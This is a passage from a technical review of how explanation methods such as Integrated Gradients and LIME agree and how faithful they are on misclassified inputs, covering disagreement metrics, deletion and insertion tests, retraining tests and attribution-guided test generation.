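Explanation methods often rank features differently in practice, but the evidence on misclassified inputs is less direct. Krishna and colleagues measured agreement on whole test sets without separating correct predictions from wrong ones. Zohdinasab and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and LIME to 500 misclassified inputs, but compared each method with a third kind of explanation rather than comparing the two with each other.

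### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies in the United States. Of these, 21 called the top-ranked features the most critical part of an explanation, and they usually looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen counted a difference in sign as a disagreement, and 18 counted a different order among the top features as one. Sixteen checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score in a loan decision.

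One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan. In one, a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the other it counted against it. The interviewee said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not the second. Checking whether an explanation makes sense is a reasonable way to look for possible errors, but it doesn't help to choose between explanations of a known error, because the one that looks strange may be accurate.

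The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Three (top-k overlap, sign agreement and rank correlation) appeared earlier. *Rank agreement* counts a shared top feature only if both methods put it in the same position, and *signed rank agreement* also requires the same sign. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the fraction of all feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

The two attributions for the 5 in the earlier table have a top-three overlap of 0.67. Their rank agreement is 0 because no region has the same position in both lists, but their pairwise rank agreement is 0.7 because they rank 7 of the 10 pairs of regions in the same order.

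Rank agreement can be very low for nearly identical explanations. Suppose two methods pick the same 11 words in the same order, except that one puts the first word last. Every word then has a different position, so rank agreement is 0 even though the overlap is 1. Krishna and colleagues also tried a version that gives partial credit for nearby positions. This pair would score 0.83 on that version, which also showed more agreement than the strict one in their data.

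### Agreement on tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues tested LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, and the gradient multiplied by the input. They used four datasets and, by their count, eight models. Two datasets were tables. COMPAS describes criminal defendants by seven features, such as age and number of prior crimes, and the models predicted whether a risk-scoring program had rated each defendant high or low risk. German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants. The other two were AG News, which contains news sentences on four topics, and a set of photographs classified by ResNet-18, a standard image network.

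The researchers used enough samples and steps that adding more barely changed the explanations, so numerical error probably explains little of the disagreement. They did not try to match the methods' other settings, such as how each represents a missing feature.

On the COMPAS network, rank correlations varied widely from one defendant to another. For 14 of the 15 pairs of methods, the correlation was negative for several defendants, meaning the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Integrated Gradients agreed closely with gradient times input and much less with the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which is the same grouping that Han and colleagues derived mathematically.

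Top-five overlap and pairwise rank agreement were slightly higher than the other measures, but they would also be higher for two random rankings. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so top-five overlap can't fall below 0.6.

| Measure on COMPAS | Average for two random rankings |
|---|---|
| Top-five overlap | 0.71 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement, top five | 0.36 |
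| Rank agreement, top five | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement, top five | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | 0 |

Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the overlap is below 0.75 or the rank correlation is below 0.5. For this dataset, an overlap of 0.75 is barely better than chance, so two methods could pass that test while having little in common.

Disagreement for the neural networks was similar to or stronger than for logistic regression, a model whose logit is a weighted sum of the features. The researchers suggest that complex models are harder to approximate. But where logistic regression showed similar disagreement, interactions between features can't be the reason, since its logit has none. The methods may have been measuring different quantities, as the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients do for any linear model.

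The methods agreed less on text than on tabular data. For AG News, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. They concluded that the methods disagree on over 90% of the top words, but this is too strong, because rank agreement counts a word as a disagreement even when both methods rank it highly but in different positions. Two random rankings of 44 words would have a rank agreement of about 0.02.

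The text results are also the best indication of how Integrated Gradients and LIME compare. In the 2022 version of the paper, LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP. Integrated Gradients correlated less with LIME and KernelSHAP than with the gradient methods. Integrated Gradients and LIME therefore seem to agree moderately on how to rank the words, but probably less on which few words matter most. Krishna and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Neely and colleagues (2021), which found that these two methods and several others disagreed on Kendall's τ, another measure of rank correlation.

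For photographs, the paper compares LIME only with KernelSHAP, and Integrated Gradients only with other gradient methods. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and an overlap of 0.95, as expected, because KernelSHAP is LIME's linear fit with different weights. Each photograph also probably had only a few regions, which left the methods little room to disagree. The regions came from outlines that people had drawn around the objects, and LIME's scores stopped changing noticeably after 50 masks, which would be too few to fit a model with 60 superpixels.

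The rank correlation across pixels between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Even a linear network could produce a correlation this low, because Integrated Gradients multiplies each coefficient by the pixel's value minus its baseline and SmoothGrad doesn't. With a mid-grey baseline, the multiplication reverses the sign for every pixel darker than grey. If dark pixels are as common as bright ones and unrelated to the coefficients, the signed rankings will be unrelated too.

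### Averages over a test set can hide what happens on errors

Krishna and colleagues averaged agreement over all the test inputs, most of which the networks probably classified correctly. The neural networks' reported accuracies show roughly how many misclassified inputs their averages include.

| Dataset | Test inputs | Accuracy | Errors, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1,482 | 84% | 237 |
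| German Credit | 200 | 70% | 60 |
| AG News | 7,600 | 91% | 709 |

(An "error" on COMPAS means that the network failed to reproduce the program's risk score. It doesn't mean that the defendant's later behaviour proved the prediction wrong.)

When a network makes few errors, two methods' average agreement over all inputs reveals almost nothing about their agreement on the errors. Suppose the average pairwise rank agreement is 0.60 and the network misclassifies 16% of the inputs. The average on correct predictions would be 0.60/0.84 = 0.71 if the methods disagreed about every pair of features on every error, and (0.60 − 0.16)/0.84 = 0.52 if they agreed about every pair. Neither figure would look unusual, so an overall average of 0.60 is compatible with any level of agreement on errors.

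An average says much about errors only when the network is usually wrong, as Garreau and Mardaoui's small CIFAR-10 network was.

Krishna and colleagues' data could show whether agreement differs on misclassified inputs if someone calculated it separately for correct and wrong predictions. But a simple split could be misleading, because networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong. If agreement also depends on confidence, misclassification would seem to affect agreement even if low confidence were the real cause. It would be better to compare each error with a correct prediction that has a similar margin between the top two classes.

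The target also needs to be the same kind of quantity for errors and correct predictions. For an error, a tester would usually explain the margin. A correct prediction has no wrong class, so the nearest equivalent is the predicted class's logit minus the runner-up's. If the study explained a margin for errors but a single logit for correct predictions, agreement could differ between the two groups because the targets differ.

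### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, to each compare five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. They said the two explanations completely agreed in 4% of cases, mostly agreed in 28%, mostly disagreed in 50% and completely disagreed in 18%.

When participants saw any disagreement, the researchers asked which explanation they would rely on. They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. When they did choose, they picked KernelSHAP in about two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. Between LIME and Integrated Gradients, the academics preferred neither, while half of the industry participants preferred LIME. These groups are very small. The 12 industry participants each saw five of the 15 possible pairs, so an average of four saw each pair.

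The reasons they gave had little to do with the network. Of the reasons for choosing Integrated Gradients, 86% were that its paper was better or showed improvements over older methods. For LIME, 54% were that it suited data in tables. A preference based on such reasons would be the same for every prediction, right or wrong.

Others chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. This accounted for 40% of the reasons academics gave and 26% of those industry participants gave. Relying on intuition may work reasonably well when a good model is correct, but it is riskier when the model is wrong. The study could not measure this difference because the researchers told participants to assume that the network had correctly predicted high risk.

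When asked how they resolved disagreements in their own work, half of those who answered described arbitrary choices, such as using a favourite method. Another 36% didn't know or didn't resolve them, and 14% used a measure such as faithfulness. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares measures of faithfulness on tabular data, points out that there are now so many that users still don't know how to proceed.

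### Grouping the explanations of 500 errors

Zohdinasab and colleagues studied only misclassified inputs: 250 images of 5s that a network took for other digits, and 250 positive film reviews that another network took for negative. Test generators produced 239 of the 250 digits, and as estimated earlier, some of those may no longer look like 5s. The reviews came from the IMDB film site's dataset, on which the network reached 88% accuracy. The researchers drew the 250 reviews at random from 1,924 natural errors and 663 generated ones, so about 186 should be natural.

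They wanted to know whether heatmaps carry the same information as simple descriptions of the whole input. For digits, the descriptions used three features:

- *Luminosity* is the number of light pixels.
- *Orientation* is the slant of a straight line fitted to the non-black pixels.
- *Moves* is the total size of the gaps between consecutive segments of the pen stroke.

For reviews, the features were the numbers of positive words, negative words and verbs. Dividing each feature's range into five intervals turns three features into a grid of 125 cells, called a feature map. An input's explanation is the cell it falls into, such as "dim, slanted and unbroken" for a digit. The 250 digits fell into 31 of the 125 cells.

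The researchers compared how each kind of explanation grouped the inputs, because a cell in the feature map's grid can't be compared directly with a heatmap. Inputs in the same cell already formed a group. To group the heatmaps, they treated each one as a list of scores, 784 for a digit and 10,000 for a review (one for each word in the network's vocabulary). They used affinity propagation, an algorithm that picks typical examples as centres and assigns the rest to them without needing the number of groups in advance. They repeated the grouping after reducing each heatmap to two numbers with t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other on a plane.

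To compare two groupings, they used a measure based on Gini impurity. Take one group of inputs from the first grouping, and let pᵢ be the share of them that belong to group i in the second. The impurity is

GI = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

A group's impurity is 0 if all its inputs belong to the same group in the second grouping. Suppose five digits have similar Integrated Gradients heatmaps, and three fall in the dimmest cell and two in the next. The impurity is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. The similarity between the two groupings is 1 minus the average impurity of the groups. This similarity depends on which grouping comes first, so the researchers calculated it both ways and kept the higher value.

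Across both tasks and all ways of grouping, the average similarity with feature maps was 0.65 for Integrated Gradients and 0.64 for LIME. A group of 100 inputs gets about this score if 77 belong to one group in the other grouping and 23 belong elsewhere. The researchers call these values relatively low and conclude that heatmaps and feature maps provide different explanations.

The overall averages hide a difference between the tasks. Averaging the paper's results separately for each task gives the following similarities with feature maps:

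| Inputs | Form of the heatmaps | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | All scores | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Digits | Reduced to two numbers | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Reviews | All scores | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Reviews | Reduced to two numbers | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Integrated Gradients was closer than LIME to the feature maps for digits, but LIME was slightly closer for reviews. LIME used only 100 samples per digit but 5,000 per review, so random variation may have lowered its result for digits. LIME's coarser regions could also have hidden differences in stroke shape that Integrated Gradients detected.

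The similarity measure also tends to favour small groups. If every input has a group to itself, each group is perfectly pure and the similarity with any other grouping is 1. For Integrated Gradients, full heatmaps gave 44 groups of about six digits each, while heatmaps reduced to two numbers gave about 19 groups of 13. With five equally common cells, random groups would score about 0.34 at the smaller size and 0.26 at the larger. This difference of 0.08 explains only part of the drop in Integrated Gradients' score, from 0.79 with full heatmaps to 0.55 with reduced ones.

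Uneven cells can raise the score too. For digit orientation, all the groupings based on reduced heatmaps scored 0.82 or 0.83, whichever method produced them. This is most likely because most of the 5s had a similar slant, so almost any group would fall mostly in one cell. The highest similarity in the digit results, 0.94 between orientation and Integrated Gradients, may therefore overstate how well the two match.

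### Equal similarity to feature maps doesn't mean the methods agree

The figures of 0.65 and 0.64 measure similarity between a method and a feature map, not agreement between Integrated Gradients and LIME. Suppose there are eight digits, one for each combination of bright or dim, upright or slanted, and broken or unbroken. Suppose also that a feature map groups them by brightness and Integrated Gradients groups them by slant. The slanted and upright groups each contain two bright and two dim digits, so the similarity between the method and the map is 0.5.

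LIME's similarity with the map is 0.5 if it groups the digits by slant, as Integrated Gradients does, and also if it groups them by whether the stroke is broken. Its similarity with Integrated Gradients is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, the lowest possible for two equal groups.

Even a direct comparison of the groupings would miss some disagreements. If LIME's heatmap for every digit were the Integrated Gradients heatmap with the signs reversed, the distances between heatmaps would be the same for both methods. The methods would then group the digits identically, even though they would disagree about whether each marked stroke was evidence for or against the wrong class.

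The two methods could be compared without any grouping, because both produced heatmaps for the same 250 digits and 250 reviews. For each digit, one could sum the Integrated Gradients scores within each LIME region and compare the sums with LIME's scores, using rank correlation and sign agreement. For each review, one could compare the scores word by word. The paper does not report these comparisons, and they could not show whether the methods agree less on errors than on correct predictions, because every input was misclassified.

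### Which explanations people found convincing

Zohdinasab and colleagues' survey covered ten digits and ten reviews, all natural errors. Participants could choose one explanation, several or none for each input. The digit survey had 29 participants and the review survey had 19.

| Explanation selected | Digits, out of 290 answers | Reviews, out of 190 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 87 (30%) | 125 (66%) |
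| LIME | 64 (22%) | 60 (32%) |
| Feature map | 71 (24%) | 74 (39%) |
| None | 108 (37%) | 25 (13%) |

The overall preference for Integrated Gradients on digits comes mostly from one image, the 5 described at the start. Without that image, Integrated Gradients has 64 votes out of 261 and LIME has 59. LIME did much better on some digits, with 10 votes to 2 on one and 9 to 1 on another, although most participants selected nothing on the second.

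The preference was more consistent for reviews. Integrated Gradients got more votes than LIME on nine of the ten and tied on the other. Both methods scored individual words, and participants saw up to ten of the highest-scoring words from each, so LIME's coarse regions can't explain this preference. In one review, Integrated Gradients marked "stupid" as a reason for the negative prediction, and 14 of the 19 participants accepted its explanation, compared with 12 for LIME's and 11 for the feature map's.

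These votes measure plausibility, which can favour an unfaithful explanation. Suppose the network had misclassified a positive review as negative because of the word "version", which happened to be common in negative training reviews. An accurate explanation would rank "version" first, but many participants would probably prefer one that highlighted "stupid".

The votes don't measure agreement between the methods either. A participant who accepted both explanations may have seen different words in each, all of which sounded negative. If two methods gave the same words the same scores, people should accept both explanations or reject both, but the totals for each method don't show how often they did.

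The high share of "none" on digits is harder to interpret. It could mean that the heatmaps were unfaithful, that the network used something participants found meaningless, or that a heatmap is a poor way to describe a misshapen digit. For example, a heatmap computed with a black baseline can't mark a missing stroke, which a person might consider the obvious reason for the mistake.

### Training a network so that the methods agree

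Instead of choosing between conflicting explanations, developers could try to train networks for which the methods agree. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name of consensus training. In its simplest form, the training process minimises

L = L_task + λ × L_disagreement

where L_task measures the network's prediction errors, L_disagreement measures how much two attributions differ on the training inputs, and λ sets how much the difference matters. *New AI Study Tackles the Transparency Problem in Black-Box Models* presents agreement as a sanity check: if the methods agree, it matters less which one a practitioner uses.

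Consensus training could improve explanations by making the network simpler. The two methods must agree on a network whose output is a sum of separate contributions from each region, so training for agreement may push the network towards such a sum. The scores would then describe the network well, but it might make more errors because it couldn't combine evidence from different regions.

But agreement can rise without the explanations becoming more faithful. In the earlier two-region example, the methods ranked the regions in opposite orders because the margin contained x₂². If training changes x₂² to x₂, both methods score the regions 0.7 and 0.5, so they agree perfectly.

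The outputs for the four masks are the same as before, and LIME's linear model is still off by 0.25 on each. Blacking out the second region still lowers the margin by 1.0, twice the region's score. The methods agree because the network now responds differently to half-bright images. That change doesn't make LIME's fit more accurate or affect what happens when a tester erases a region.

Consensus training also wouldn't reduce the network's dependence on a feature that both methods miss. For example, both methods give the black corner of the 5 without its tail a score of 0, however strongly the network depends on it, so there is no disagreement to penalize.

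Consensus training has a more basic limitation for someone investigating a particular error, because it produces a different network. The new network may classify the image correctly or misclassify it for another reason, so agreement between its heatmaps can't establish why the original network got the image wrong.

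## Does changing the highlighted input undo the error?

Changing the regions or words that a heatmap highlights sometimes corrects a misclassification, but researchers rarely count how often. They usually measure how quickly one class's score changes as they remove or restore parts of the input. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on thousands of misclassified photographs but leaves out LIME. Studies that scored both LIME and Integrated Gradients did not analyze misclassified inputs separately.

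### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test checks whether an attribution puts the most important parts of the input first. It has four steps:

1. Rank the regions from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top region with a fill, such as black, and record the target's new score.
3. Replace the next region as well, and continue until none of the original image is left.
4. Plot the score against the share of the image removed and calculate the area under the curve.

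A small area is better because it means the score fell early. An insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the regions in the same order, so a large area is better. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* applies both tests to LIME and points out that neither measures whether the regions would mean anything to a person.

The earlier two-region example, with a margin of x₁x₂² + 0.2x₁ − 0.1, shows how to use the tests to choose between the two methods. Both regions are white. LIME ranks the first region higher, and Integrated Gradients ranks the second higher.

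| Ranking | Full image | Top region removed | Both removed | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

LIME's deletion curve has an average height of (1.1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.5 over the first half and −0.1 over the second, so the area is 0.20. LIME scores better on both tests, and of the two methods' top regions, only LIME's corrects the error when removed.

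But the gradient at the full image is (1.2, 2), so a test that dimmed the top region by only 10% would favour Integrated Gradients. Deletion favours LIME here because LIME fits its model to the same kind of altered image, and deletion tests tend to favour methods that themselves delete features.

This is only a tendency, and the earlier four-region margin, x₁x₂x₃ + 0.3x₄ − 0.5, is an exception. LIME with equal weights ranks x₄ first there, and Integrated Gradients ranks it last. Integrated Gradients has the lower deletion area (−0.11 against −0.09) and the higher insertion area (−0.09 against −0.11), so it does better on both tests. Deletion starts from the full image, whereas the product is already 0 in most of LIME's masks.

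*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) found that KernelSHAP, a close relative of LIME, had the best areas under the deletion and insertion curves among six methods on two datasets. Integrated Gradients was nearly as good and much faster. The models predicted numbers instead of classes, so there were no misclassifications to explain.

### A falling score may not correct the answer

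The area under the curve doesn't show whether the network's answer changes, or whether the new answer is the true class or another wrong one. Someone investigating an error should also record the first step at which the true class scores highest.

Even that can be misleading, because the network assigns a class even to a blank image. In the two-region example, the black image has a margin of −0.1, so removing both regions corrects the error regardless of how they are ranked. A correction supports the heatmap only if it happens after fewer removals than it would if the regions were removed in random order.

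### Scores on misclassified photographs

Gu and colleagues tested three image networks. For each one, they collected 5,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly and 2,000 that it misclassified, and divided each photograph into 50 superpixels. Each explanation was for the probability the network gave to one class. For the misclassified photographs, they explained the wrong class and the true class separately.

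They tested a method called "Gradient Integral", which is presumably standard Integrated Gradients, since they cite the original paper for it. They also tested RISE, which averages over random masks, and a greedy search that ranks regions one at a time. At each step, the search adds the region that does most to raise the target's probability when shown and lower it when removed. PhaseWin, their own method, approximates this search but runs the network about half as often, because it sets aside weak candidates instead of rescoring every region at every step.

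The table gives the results for ResNet-101, with the insertion area first and the deletion area second.

| Method | Correct predictions | Errors, wrong class | Errors, true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.506 / 0.335 | 0.293 / 0.162 | 0.092 / 0.049 |
| RISE | 0.608 / 0.243 | 0.373 / 0.107 | 0.146 / 0.032 |
| Greedy search | 0.793 / 0.145 | 0.667 / 0.056 | 0.436 / 0.018 |
| PhaseWin | 0.767 / 0.156 | 0.631 / 0.058 | 0.387 / 0.019 |

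Integrated Gradients does much worse on errors when judged by insertion alone, with its score falling from 0.506 to 0.293 and then to 0.092. It does much better when judged by deletion alone, because a smaller area is better and the area falls from 0.335 to 0.049.

Both trends could arise because the target's probability is lower to begin with. The deletion curve starts at the network's probability for the class on the full image, and the insertion curve ends there. Suppose this probability is 0.8 for one image and 0.2 for another, and the curves have the same shape. Every point on the second curve is a quarter as high, so the area under it is a quarter as large, even though the two rankings are equally good.

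A random ranking is a better reference. If both tests use the same fill, its insertion and deletion areas should be about equal on average, because both tests show the network random sets of regions. The ratio of insertion area to deletion area should therefore be about 1 for a random ranking and higher for a good one. For Integrated Gradients, the ratio is 1.5 on correct predictions, 1.8 for the wrong class and 1.9 for the true class. For RISE, it is 2.5, 3.5 and 4.6.

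These ratios give no sign that either method ranks regions worse on misclassified inputs, but they don't prove that the rankings are better there either. A network very confident in its answer may stay confident after several important regions are deleted, which keeps the deletion area large even for a good ranking.

The choice of network made more difference. On CLIP ViT-L/14, a transformer trained to match images with text, Integrated Gradients had an insertion area of 0.421 and a deletion area of 0.501 on correct predictions. The ratio of insertion to deletion is 0.8, which suggests a ranking slightly worse than random. The ratio was also below 1 on errors, for both the wrong class and the true class.

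The greedy search and PhaseWin lead, but this is weak evidence that they are more faithful. Both choose regions using the sum of an insertion score and one minus a deletion score, so they directly optimise the measures Gu and colleagues use to judge them. RISE may have a milder advantage because it also relies on masking.

However, the greedy search provides some evidence about undoing errors. Gu and colleagues report the highest probability the target class reaches as the regions are restored, averaged over the images. On ResNet-101's errors, with the true class as the target, this average was 0.66 for the greedy search, 0.33 for RISE and 0.25 for Integrated Gradients.

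The network gave the true class a probability below 50% on every full image here, because another class scored higher. Any class above 50% must be the network's answer. For the true class's peak probability to average 0.66, it must have passed 50% at some point on at least 32% of the images, even if it reached 100% on all of those. So hiding part of the image would have corrected at least 640 of the 2,000 errors.

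The averages for RISE and Integrated Gradients are too low to guarantee any corrections, but corrections are still possible because the true class can rank first with a probability below 50%. The greedy search also tries many partial images for each photograph, so some of its corrections may be accidents caused by odd-looking masks.

*Less is More* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of this kind of search, argues that existing methods don't produce good attributions for wrong predictions. Compared with HSIC, another method based on masking, its search improved the insertion score by 2.5% on correct predictions and 18.4% on wrong ones. The average highest confidence on wrong predictions rose by 81%, but the search also uses confidence to choose its regions, so much of this gain is to be expected.

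### Integrated Gradients and LIME on the same tests

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) made the closest direct comparison in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. They removed the features each explanation method ranked highest from the inputs of four security systems and tracked the score of the originally predicted class. A smaller area under the resulting curve is better because it means the score fell faster as features were removed.

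| System | Input | Number of features | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | Source code | 50 | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Mimicus+ | PDF files | 135 | 0.257 | 0.206 |
| Drebin+ | Android apps | Thousands | 0.580 | 0.446 |
| DAMD | Android bytecode | Up to about 520,000 | 0.919 | 0.499 |

Integrated Gradients did better than LIME on three systems and about the same on the fourth. Warnecke and colleagues attribute the advantage of gradient-based methods to their access to the network's internals. LIME's small number of samples is another likely reason. It used 500 altered copies of each input, which may be enough to rank 50 tokens but is far too few for hundreds of thousands of instructions. LIME's disadvantage grows with the number of features in every row of the table, although the systems also differ in other ways.

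These results are averages over ordinary inputs. The systems were between 91% and 99% accurate, so errors probably had little effect on the averages.

Two methods can also score similarly while giving contradictory explanations. In one example, VulDeePecker correctly detected a buffer overflow, a bug where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Integrated Gradients highlighted a call to the function "wmemset", while LIME highlighted a call to "memmove" and marked "wmemset" as evidence against a vulnerability. Yet their average deletion scores on VulDeePecker differ by only 0.003.

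On images, *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports mixed results. Integrated Gradients beat LIME on MNIST in both insertion, where higher is better (0.97 against 0.81), and deletion, where lower is better (0.13 against 0.39). It also did better on the small photographs of CIFAR. On ImageNet, LIME did better in insertion (0.34 against 0.27) and Integrated Gradients did better in deletion (0.03 against 0.05). Scores varied a lot between images, and the standard deviation of the insertion score on ImageNet was about 0.25 for LIME and 0.23 for Integrated Gradients. The survey notes that methods based on image regions struggle at low resolution, which may explain LIME's weaker results on the smaller images. It doesn't give separate scores for misclassified inputs.

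### Unnatural test images

A photograph with half its regions blacked out looks unlike anything in a normal training set. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may change because the network never saw such images during training. If so, a fall in the wrong class's score would reveal little about why the network misclassified the original image.

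The fill is hard to choose, even when it looks harmless. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) found that the network could sometimes still recognise the object in the blurred images used in earlier insertion tests. It used a stronger blur for both tests, and this changed RISE's scores, so scores from papers with different fills are not directly comparable.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined this problem with a network that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They ran deletion tests on several attribution methods, though not LIME or Integrated Gradients, and replaced the removed patches in four ways. The "black" and "white" fills used values far outside the range of the test scans. Attention masking needs no fill because it removes a patch from the transformer's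 calculations.

| Ranking | Black | White | Scan's lowest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods score about the same as a random ranking, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, scores slightly worse. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beats the random ranking by 0.176. A poor choice of fill can therefore make a good attribution score no better than a random one.

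In the deletion tests by Poolpol and colleagues, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines gradients with attention, take the top two places whichever fill replaces the removed patches, and their confidence intervals overlap. The fill mainly affects how clearly the test separates these two from the other methods. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how the test removes patches.

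The study also shows why a deletion test should track the same class that the heatmap explains. When the researchers averaged the heatmaps over all three classes, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random ranking's 0.512. Similarly, a heatmap that accurately explains the wrong class could still score badly in a test that tracks the true class.

The choice between the predicted and the true class would have affected many of the researchers' scans, because the network was only 57% accurate and so misclassified about 50 of the 116 in the test set. The researchers list this choice among the decisions that can change a test's result, but they did not report separate scores for misclassified scans.

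### Retraining the network on altered images

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) tries to solve the problem of unfamiliar images with a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It removes the top-ranked pixels from the images, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network has seen such images in training, a fall in accuracy suggests the missing pixels contained useful information. The test takes a lot of computation because the researchers repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed.

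Integrated Gradients did poorly when *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* ran ROAR on CIFAR-10. Removing the pixels it ranked highest didn't lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone, while removing those Grad-CAM ranked highest lowered it sooner. The paper did not test LIME.

Despite this result, Integrated Gradients may still have described the original network correctly. Neighbouring pixels often carry similar information, so a new network may work around scattered gaps more easily than the loss of a whole patch. When the researchers smoothed the heatmaps of their own method, its score rose to match Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps in ROAR and a related test, ROAD. LIME might benefit from the same bias, because it gives all the pixels in a superpixel the same score.

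A heatmap can also score poorly under ROAR even if it identifies the only feature the network relies on, because other features may carry the same information. According to the original ROAR paper, accuracy may not fall until all the features carrying that information are removed.

The main problem with using ROAR to explain an error is that it tests a different network, which may not make the same mistake. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR's scores come from a series of retrained models, so they indicate which features matter in the dataset more than which ones a particular model used.

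ROAR can also give a correct explanation of an error a low score. Suppose a heatmap accurately marks the stroke that made a network misread a 5 as a 9. Removing such misleading strokes from the training and test images could raise accuracy, but ROAR scores a method higher when accuracy falls.

### Using attributions to cause errors

If an attribution identifies the parts of an input that matter, it should also help someone turn a correct prediction into an error. Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025) tested this in *XMutant* by repeatedly altering the parts of inputs that the attributions highlighted. They compared the results with those of DeepJanus, a test generator that chooses its alterations at random.

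The film review experiment started with 174 reviews that a network classified correctly. At each step, a program picked a word, with higher-scoring words more likely to be chosen. It then replaced the word with a synonym or, for an adjective or adverb, added a synonym after it, so that "promptly" became "promptly and quickly". With LIME and Integrated Gradients, the program added a synonym only to words that counted against the current prediction, since repeating those words should weaken that prediction. The table shows the share of reviews that the network then misclassified.

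| Steps | LIME | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 16% | 14% | 7% |
| 50 | 60% | 64% | 41% | 21% |
| 100 | 76% | 76% | 56% | 32% |

After 100 steps, LIME and Integrated Gradients both had more than twice the failure rate of random choice. Both did better than SmoothGrad, probably in part because the program used SmoothGrad only to measure a word's importance, not whether the word supported the prediction. The gap between LIME and Integrated Gradients at 50 steps is too small to matter with 174 reviews.

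Chen and colleagues considered LIME too slow to be practical for generating tests and left it out of their experiment on digits. They started with 1,977 correctly classified images and moved the control points that define each digit's outline. They used the heatmaps to choose which point to move and, in one version, which direction to move it. The table shows the share of digits misclassified after 200 steps when the program grouped heatmap pixels around each control point.

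| Heatmap | Random direction | Towards the heatmap's local centre |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 24% | 77% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 21% | 74% |
| Integrated Gradients | 27% | 60% |

Choosing both the point and the direction at random reached 15%. The direction therefore mattered far more than which method produced the heatmap. Integrated Gradients did best when used to choose only the point and worst when also used to choose the direction, so the result depends on how the program uses the scores. Some of the improvement may have little to do with the heatmaps' accuracy, because moves in random directions partly cancel out, while repeated moves towards a similar place add up.

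Not all of the altered digits were real errors, either. For one of the best versions, human assessors recognised about 90% of the sampled failures as digits, but only about 70% still showed the original digit.

Causing an error is also easier than undoing one when there are many classes, because any of nine wrong answers counts as a failure for a digit, but only one answer corrects a misclassification. The film reviews have only two classes, so the experiment would be easy to reverse. An experimenter could start with misclassified reviews, edit the words that each method ranks highest, and count the edits needed to correct the answer. Random edits to the same reviews would show how many corrections to expect by chance.

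## Do the methods find a cause of error that researchers planted?

Researchers can test an attribution method by planting the cause of an error. They train or alter a network so that it misclassifies inputs for a known reason, then check whether the method's heatmap shows that reason. In deletion tests, by contrast, they judge a heatmap without knowing what the network used.

Some planted causes are visible in the input, such as a blue sky that appeared behind every bird in the training set, or a small patch that triggers one particular wrong answer wherever it appears. A heatmap can mark the sky or the patch. Other causes lie outside the input, such as wrong labels in the training data or weights overwritten by a software bug. No pixel causes such an error, so the heatmap can at most differ from the one that a network without the fault would produce for the same image.

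### Backgrounds, labels and unfamiliar images

Adebayo and colleagues, whose test with mislabelled birds and dogs was described earlier, planted four faults in all: a misleading background, wrong training labels, damaged weights and images unlike the training data. They tested about 15 attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and LIME with 50 superpixels and 1,000 masks.

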